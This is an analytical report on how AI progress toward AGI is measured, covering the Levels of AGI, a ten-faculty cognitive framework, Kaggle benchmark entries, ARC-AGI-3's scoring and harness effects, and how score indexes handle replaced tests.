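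Morris and colleagues modeled their framework on the levels of driving automation, which gave people a clear way to discuss cars that only partly drive themselves. They rate an AI system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
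| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
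| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and factual accuracy, so the systems were "Emerging AGI" overall. "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

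The levels describe what a system can do, which may be more than its users get from it. DALL-E 2 counts as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But many users couldn't write prompts that got its best work, so in practice it may have been only Competent. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to use a very capable system as just a tool.

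### Why nobody could measure a level

Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark, and they call their placement of the examples approximate. They leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too.

These gaps can decide the grade. Suppose a battery has 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 70 of them. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if it means 90%, the same grade it would get for matching the median on 10 tasks.

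Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier than showing that it meets one, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding such tasks because no fixed list could cover everything a general intelligence can do. That would make it harder for systems to reach the top of the test, but a "Competent" rating might then require more than it did a few years earlier.

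Without tests, people have mostly repeated the original ratings. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites the "Emerging" rating for ChatGPT and Gemini, although several generations of models have since carried those names. Newer results don't translate into levels. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra as scoring 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The first result must be far beyond the median skilled adult, in a subject where the models of 2023 were only Emerging. But neither score is a percentile among skilled adults, and there is no rule for how many such results make a Competent AGI.

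### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues tried to supply the missing list by dividing general intelligence into ten broad abilities, which they call faculties, and most of those into narrower ones.

| Faculty | Definition | One of its narrower abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Counting the objects in a scene |
| Generation | Producing outputs such as text, speech, movements and computer actions | Controlling the pitch and rhythm of speech |
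| Attention | Focusing on particular things perceived, thoughts or demands of a task | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction | Learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to do something when the moment comes |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles | Finding the likeliest explanation |
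| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own mental processes | Estimating how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour toward a goal | Holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain | Working out cause and effect |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Negotiating |

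The first eight faculties are basic building blocks. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties because they require several of the others at once. To solve a problem, for instance, a system has to perceive the problem, recall relevant knowledge, plan the steps and reason through them.

Burnell and colleagues chose the ten because research on people suggests that each matters for intelligent behaviour. They draw on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, a wider range of evidence than the test correlations behind the AGI Score's list. This evidence can reveal separate abilities where there might seem to be only one. In people, the ability to learn a skill through practice can work independently of the ability to learn facts, so the framework lists it separately.

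Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and expect it to fit machines imperfectly. Some human abilities may not matter for an AI system, and AI systems already have some that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. AI systems can also take in text directly, while people have to see, hear or touch it. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

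The definitions cover what a system can do, not how it does it, which matters most for memory. Burnell and colleagues regard short-term and long-term memory as mechanisms of the human brain, so they assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Since they also test the whole system, including its tools, a product that saves notes between sessions could get credit for memory under their framework and none under the AGI Score.

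Some of the abilities are hard to separate. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has a memory problem. Testers can't tell these apart with a single question at the end of a test, so they also have to check what the system knew just after the correction.

### From tasks to a profile

The protocol for testing a system has three stages. First, testers give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should test particular abilities and stay private to prevent contamination, and an independent organisation should audit both the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks to vary in format and difficulty, and to include some that people find easy and AI systems find hard.

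Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge people develop through schooling.

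Equal access to tools makes the comparison fair, but it can change what the test measures. If both the system and the people can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well they search. Burnell and colleagues think testers will have to settle such cases one test at a time.

In the third stage, testers calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns:

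- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real contexts.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Few people would meet the second pattern, which requires scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so (½ to the tenth power). In practice, people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, which raises the share. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, it is one person in 11. So a system can fall short of this pattern and still have a better profile than most people.

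The same arithmetic qualifies Burnell and colleagues' claim that a system above all ten medians can match at least half of the sample. The claim is true of each faculty separately, but a system just above every median would beat only about one person in 11 on all ten at once. The third pattern is less affected, because at most 1% of people beat a system with that pattern on any given faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one of the ten.

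### Combining results within a faculty

To place a system among people on "reasoning", testers need one reasoning score for the system and one for each person. The simplest way is to combine the results of all the reasoning tasks, for example by averaging them. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, a family of statistical models common in educational testing, could be more informative. In one common version, the chance of success on a task is

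1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong performers from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Tasks that separate people well count for more in the estimate of θ than tasks that don't, and the people don't all have to take the same tasks, as long as the sets overlap.

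This model assumes that a task is equally difficult for all test-takers of the same ability. That is doubtful here because Burnell and colleagues deliberately include tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, so difficulties estimated from people may not apply to AI.

Burnell and colleagues want testers to report how uncertain each result is, whichever method they use. Results can be uncertain because prompts may be poor, tasks may not isolate the faculty being tested, and a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

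Burnell and colleagues don't add the ten results together. They argue that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They also say that researchers don't yet know how much each faculty matters for practical work, so there is little basis for choosing weights. But a profile still requires some weighting, because someone has to decide how much planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, working memory and two other abilities each contribute to the result for executive functions.

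### One score, two groups of people

The choice between Morris and colleagues' skilled adults and Burnell and colleagues' broader sample can move a system a long way. If scores in a group follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, a system that scores x has the percentile

100 × Φ((x − m) / s)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. The table applies this to an invented programming test. A model scores 70, and its successor scores 80.

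| Reference group | Mean | Standard deviation | Percentile at 70 | Percentile at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 60 | 15 | 75th | 91st |
| Adults who program | 75 | 10 | 31st | 69th |

The first model's score of 70 is (70 − 60)/15 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations above the average for educated adults, but (70 − 75)/10 = −0.5, or half a standard deviation below, the average for programmers. The 10-point gain from the first model to the second raises the rank by 16 percentile points among educated adults and 38 among programmers, because a larger share of programmers score between 70 and 80.

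A model's percentile depends on the spread of human scores as well as the mean. If the educated adults still averaged 60 but had a standard deviation of 25, the first model would be at the 66th percentile instead of the 75th.

Both comparison groups are reasonable. An employer who wants to know whether a system could do a programmer's job should compare it with programmers. For a faculty such as attention, which everyone has, it is hard to say who the "skilled" adults would be, so a broad sample makes more sense. But percentiles from the two frameworks are not interchangeable, so a system above the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties would not automatically be a Competent AGI.

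The sample size also limits precision. With 100 people, a result at the 75th percentile has a standard error of about 4 percentile points, and the 99th percentile would depend on a single person.

### One system, different tasks

A percentile partly corrects for task difficulty. If testers choose harder tasks and scores fall equally for people and the system, the system's percentile stays the same. The percentile changes when the new mix of tasks suits people and the system differently.

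Suppose people average 50 on tests of both planning and inhibitory control, with a standard deviation of 10 on each and a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores. A system scores 70 in planning and 40 in inhibitory control.

| Planning | Inhibitory control | Combined score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 62.5 | 92nd |
| 50% | 50% | 55 | 72nd |
| 25% | 75% | 47.5 | 39th |

The system and the people are the same in each row, and all three mixes test executive functions. Using many varied tasks, as Burnell and colleagues advise, reduces the risk of an extreme mix, but their list doesn't define the right mix.

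A real test shows how much a narrower choice can matter. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning benchmark in which models draw up shift schedules for employees. Software computes the best possible schedule, and a model's answer gets a score from 0 to 100 against it. The problems range from 105 shift assignments to 3,360. The average score of all the models falls from 81.5 on small schedules to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, and the order of the models changes:

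| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by about 32 points on medium schedules and loses by about 16 on large ones. GPT-5.4 is ahead if all three sizes are weighted equally, but Claude would lead if large schedules made up more than about 56% of the test and the other two sizes split the rest equally. Scoring the models against human results could change the ranking again. Few people could plan thousands of shifts by hand, so a score of 30 on a large schedule might correspond to a higher percentile than a score of 90 on a small one.

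### The Kaggle competition

The scheduling benchmark was an entry in a competition that Google DeepMind held with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. In their announcement, Burnell and colleagues invited people to design tests for the five faculties where existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition was open from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

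One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V. According to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), an announcement from their employer, Eros Innovation, GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure. For example, a model might say it is only 40% sure and still answer as if it were certain. The researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but the announcement gives no scores.

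Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. One of its two designers explains it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku once spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and it kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

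In the other set, the player sends out creatures to fight and must learn by trial which ones beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing alternatives until about turn 13, when the game reversed the creatures' strengths. The designer attributes this to weak working memory as well as poor flexibility. That explanation is plausible, but it means a lost game doesn't test one ability alone.

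All five people who tried the fighting games found them trivial. This suggests a gap between people and some models, but five testers are far from the representative sample the protocol requires. With only five people, percentiles can only be multiples of 20.

The designer has two doubts about the exercise. A score depends on both a model's ability and how well the prompt draws it out, so the designer would prefer to test many prompts and report a range. There is also little evidence that success in such games predicts success at real work. Burnell and colleagues accept this second point, saying that researchers still have to show how the faculties relate to practical tasks and that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the actual job.

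The designer also finds it odd to credit language models with cognitive abilities, because they may not have minds. Both Google DeepMind frameworks avoid this objection by grading only what a system can do. A planning score, for example, measures how good a system's plans are, regardless of what happens inside the system.

Other critics complained about the judging. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an article from nocode.tech, reports that users of the forum Hacker News dismissed another grand prize winner as obviously AI-generated. The article doesn't name the entry or examine its tasks, and it uses the story to promote software-building tools, so it is weak evidence that the test was bad. A test written with AI help could still be good. The independent audit in Burnell and colleagues' protocol would be a better way to judge the test's quality than guessing who wrote it.

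### Still no profile of a real model

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind appears not to have published a profile of a real one since. In November 2026 Oran Kelly, who also worked on the framework, announced the company's next public benchmark in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). Its 544 prompts are instead meant to test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This addresses the randomness that Burnell and colleagues warned about.

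The competition entries contain results for real models, but each covers only one faculty. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, tested seven models on 100 items each in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 out of 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53, and Gemma 3 27B came last with 0.30.

GPT-5.4 scored 53% on one entrant's test of metacognition and 71% on another's test of planning. The metacognition test may be harder, so these scores don't show that the model's metacognition is weaker than its planning. To compare the two abilities, someone would have to give both tests to the same representative sample of people.

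## One model at 62.7% and 99.9%: ARC-AGI-3

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to take the same tests, but nobody has yet done this for all ten faculties. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, did it on a smaller scale with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 short computer games that it released in March 2026. Members of the public played every game, and their results set the standard for the models. The games test how efficiently a player learns something unfamiliar, so they cover only a few of the abilities in the broader frameworks. But how much the harness can change a score is unusually well documented for these games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

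### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the test's designers tried to keep existing knowledge from helping. The games contain no numbers, letters or familiar objects such as keys and flowers, and green never means "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

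Early models sometimes won a level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade classic Breakout.

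Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games to get their official scores, and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

### Counting moves

For the human baseline, ARC Prize let members of the public play each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished it. If an even number of players finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

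A model's score on a level depends on how its number of moves compares with that baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the human baseline and a is the model's number of moves. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero. The levels of a game then go into a weighted average, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

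game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + n × sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A game score can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the plain average over all the games.

Suppose a model finishes four of the six levels in a game.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (maximum) | 1.15 |
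| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | | | | **6.15** |

The game score is 6.15/21, or about 29%. This is already below the limit for finishing four levels, which is 10/21, or about 48%, so the limit doesn't change the score. Another model that finished all six levels but took twice as many moves as the baseline would get 25%, a lower score even though it finished the game. The scores alone wouldn't show which model had failed to finish.

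Only moves count against a model, so it can reason for as long as it likes before each one without losing points. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, by which point finishing would earn it at most 4% for that level.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But in its records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, players solved the whole game only 145 times, or 42%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the same records that the average tester scored 48%. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who didn't finish that level, so a system that scores 100% has done far better than a typical person.

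ARC Prize also changed the baseline in April 2026. Until then, it compared models with the second-best player on each level and capped the level score at 100%. One lucky run could make that standard too strict, so ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap. It estimated that scores would rise by about half a percentage point. That is small next to a score of 60%, but it is as much as the best model scored at launch.

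### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The leading models could do almost nothing with the games at first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. The record then rose as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard, with a new prompt |
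| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the first verified leading model to solve a whole game, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the model's full test cost close to $20,000. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had beaten before.

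In November, Gemini 4 scored 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, but these scores can't simply be added to this series, because ARC Prize's list of results doesn't state the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. The games still separate weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% in September, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October.

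Even the standard harness changed during the year. Its first prompt told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, as a hint that they could leave themselves notes, but GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only a move. In June, ARC Prize changed the prompt to make the option explicit. It didn't rerun the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000 (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Some of the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.4% to Sol's 7.8% may therefore come from the new prompt.

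### What a model keeps between moves

With the standard harness, each turn in July 2026 worked like this:

1. The model received the current grid, along with a record of earlier moves and its own earlier replies.
2. It reasoned privately about what to do.
3. It wrote a reply, which contained its next move and any notes it wanted to keep.
4. The harness made the move, saved the reply and discarded the private reasoning.

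The harness also dropped the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 grids, while some games run to hundreds of moves. A model could lose an important early discovery unless it kept copying it into newer notes.

OpenAI's harness retained the model's private reasoning, so the model could use its earlier thinking on the next turn. It also used compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long conversation to make room, instead of dropping old messages. ARC Prize later adopted both features in its Provider Adapter, which uses the context-management tools each company has built for its own models. Testers can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's version carries over.

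Suppose a model presses a key and sees an object rotate. It reasons that the object's direction determines where the next colour will go, so it should turn the object before using it. If its reply contains only the move, the standard harness keeps the key press and discards the reasoning. On the next turn, the model has to work out the rule again from the grids and may arrive at a different one.

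Bigio and Sanders noticed this in recordings of Sol, which spent a long time on every move and made little progress. Turning on both settings raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output text to a sixth of what it had been. They give no separate scores for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

A model can partly overcome the limits of the standard harness by taking good notes. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a series of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes these notes as more precise and compact than those of other models. A score with the standard harness therefore depends partly on how well a model chooses what to write down, as well as how well it learns the game.

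### Astra's twelve runs

ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
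| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six runs, and they come from different settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. The small differences among the Provider Adapter's scores mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points.

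With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort using the standard harness. This complicates OpenAI's explanation. If "none" means that the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, so retained reasoning can't explain the 61.5-point gap between the two harnesses at that setting. Compaction, or some other difference between the setups, would have to explain it. Losing old observations may have hurt Astra at least as much as losing its reasoning.

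Oddly, Astra also scored twice as high on the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Without private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness saves. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning and be lost after each turn.

With the Provider Adapter, runs cost the least at maximum reasoning effort, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns. The adapter was cheaper than the standard harness at every effort setting. ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens across 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses.

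The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. A person cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game solved. Astra was more efficient than people in moves but cost far more per game, and the score doesn't take cost into account.

### How much of the jump came from the model?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included a table listing Astra at 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra used the company's own harness, which changed two settings. The comparison spread widely, often without the footnote. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had left the footnote out.

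The jump of 92.1 points combines a new model with a new harness. ARC Prize tested Astra with both, so one way to split it uses only official scores on the semi-private games:

- Changing the model with the standard harness adds 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points.
- Changing the harness with Astra adds 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points.

The other order changes the harness first, which requires a score for Sol with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. ARC Prize hasn't published one. OpenAI's 38.3% is for the 25 public games, on which Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness, not 7.8%. There are several ways to estimate the missing score, all of which assume that OpenAI's July harness and ARC Prize's Provider Adapter have about the same effect.

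| Assumption about Sol with the adapter | Sol's estimated score | Harness effect | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same score as on the public games | 38.3% | 30.5 | 61.6 |
| The same gain in points, +25 | 32.8% | 25.0 | 67.1 |
| The same ratio, 2.9 times higher | 22.5% | 14.7 | 77.4 |

The model accounts for more than half of the jump in all of these versions, from 55 points in the official split to 77 in the last row. The harness adds more points for Astra than for Sol, perhaps because a stronger model uses its memory better. TNW misleadingly credits the harness instead of the model in its headline, although it also calls the like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% enormous in the article.

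The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows how the two sets of games compare for a model like Sol. The technical report says the public games are easier, and the scores of Sol and Opus 4.8 fit this. But ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder and scores on the semi-private ones should be higher. The model's share would fall below half only if Sol scored more than about 54% with the adapter, far above its 38.3% on the public games.

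The scoring ceiling also affects the split. Astra had almost no room to improve on 99.9%, so harder games might have shown a larger gap between it and Sol, or a larger benefit from the harness. The model effect includes every change inside the model. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, the resulting gain would count as a model effect even if it helped with nothing else. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour names, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

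### A common harness or the provider's own?

ARC Prize originally kept harnesses out of its official scores. It argued that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, and that scores achieved with such help measure the designer's intelligence. Its early tests supported the second point. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. Researchers had developed the harness using a few public games, and the benefit didn't carry over reliably to the rest.

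OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no hints about the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Users of those products get a model that remembers its earlier thinking, so a test without the settings underestimates what the products can do. Developers who use the model through OpenAI's older interface may get something closer to the standard harness.

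A common harness makes it easier to compare companies' models, but identical conditions can still favour one company. Removing private reasoning hurts OpenAI's models more if they rely on it more than rival models do. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked features already available to Claude. If it had, the test put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

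The comparison with people is also some reason to use the Provider Adapter. Human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that forgets its own after every move plays under harsher conditions than the people who set the baseline. Extra tools, however, would give the model an advantage over those players. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built a maze solver for one game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a computer to program nor a notepad.

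François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, made a similar distinction in response to OpenAI's July report. He objects to harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considers it acceptable when testers report the settings and the cost.

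ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. This is right, because people choosing between products need different numbers from people comparing the underlying models. But anyone measuring the gain between two generations should still use the same harness for both. In July, OpenAI had recommended comparing models with its two settings on, yet in its September table it used Sol's score with them off. It could at least have shown Astra's 62.7% as well.

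### What a perfect score shows

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented Astra at a news conference on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a prediction that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model." TNW goes further, writing that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The score was prominent in the launch, but OpenAI also supported its claim with results in mathematics, computer use and cybersecurity.

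The launch announcement quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark." At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that even models that could solve a game would need far more exploration than people. The result contradicted that prediction and is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games efficiently.

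The words "on the benchmark" limit the claim. ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and another co-founder, Mike Knoop, said there wasn't enough evidence to call it that. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the benchmark's games cover a narrow range of skills. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Real work often has unclear goals and no explicit signal of success.

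Software built specifically for the games can also score well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs without an internet connection. That is higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, though on different games. Few people would conclude from this that the system is closer to AGI than Astra.

A model can score 100% without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize has described 100% as requiring that. Because a level can earn up to 1.15, high scores on some levels can make up for a lower score on another. In a game with six levels, a model that earns the maximum on the first five can still score 100% for the game if it takes about 26% more moves than the human baseline on the last.

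Astra's results on other tests were less dramatic. It scored 61 on an index of several tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol, and did worse than Sol on a set of workplace tasks. An EconoTimes article from October 2026 says the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

The published score also changed around the launch, from 98.6% in a draft given to journalists to 99.9% in the announcement. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best result at any effort. This is a simpler explanation than the one offered by Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University, who criticised the shifting figures as "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating tests under different conditions until the number improves. Choosing the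 best of six runs does favour the model slightly, but it adds only 1.3 points, compared with 37 for the harness.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so a later model can't improve on the leading score, even if it is much better at learning new games. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

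## When an index replaces its tests: Artificial Analysis, METR and Epoch

ARC-AGI-3 could measure progress among the leading models for about eight months before one scored 100%. Epoch AI puts the usual lifetime of a benchmark at one to three years. After that the benchmark is saturated, which means the best models score too close to the maximum for the results to show which is better.

Suppose one model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 98. The successor makes half as many mistakes, but its score is only 2 points higher, which could be due to luck or two faulty questions. A third model could be far better than both and still score at most 2 points higher than the successor.

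Anyone who wants to track progress for more than a few years therefore has to replace the tests and find a way to compare old scores with new ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, restarts its scale when it changes its tests. METR expresses results in hours of human work, a unit that stays the same when the tasks change. Epoch AI uses linking to put old and new tests on one scale.

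### Artificial Analysis: the top score falls from 73 to 50

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results, with a maximum of 100. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, replaced three of the ten tests. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these changes:

| Dropped | Added |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | GDPval-AA, realistic work tasks from 44 occupations |
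| LiveCodeBench, programming-contest problems | AA-Omniscience, factual questions that also measure hallucination |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school pupils | CritPt, physics problems |

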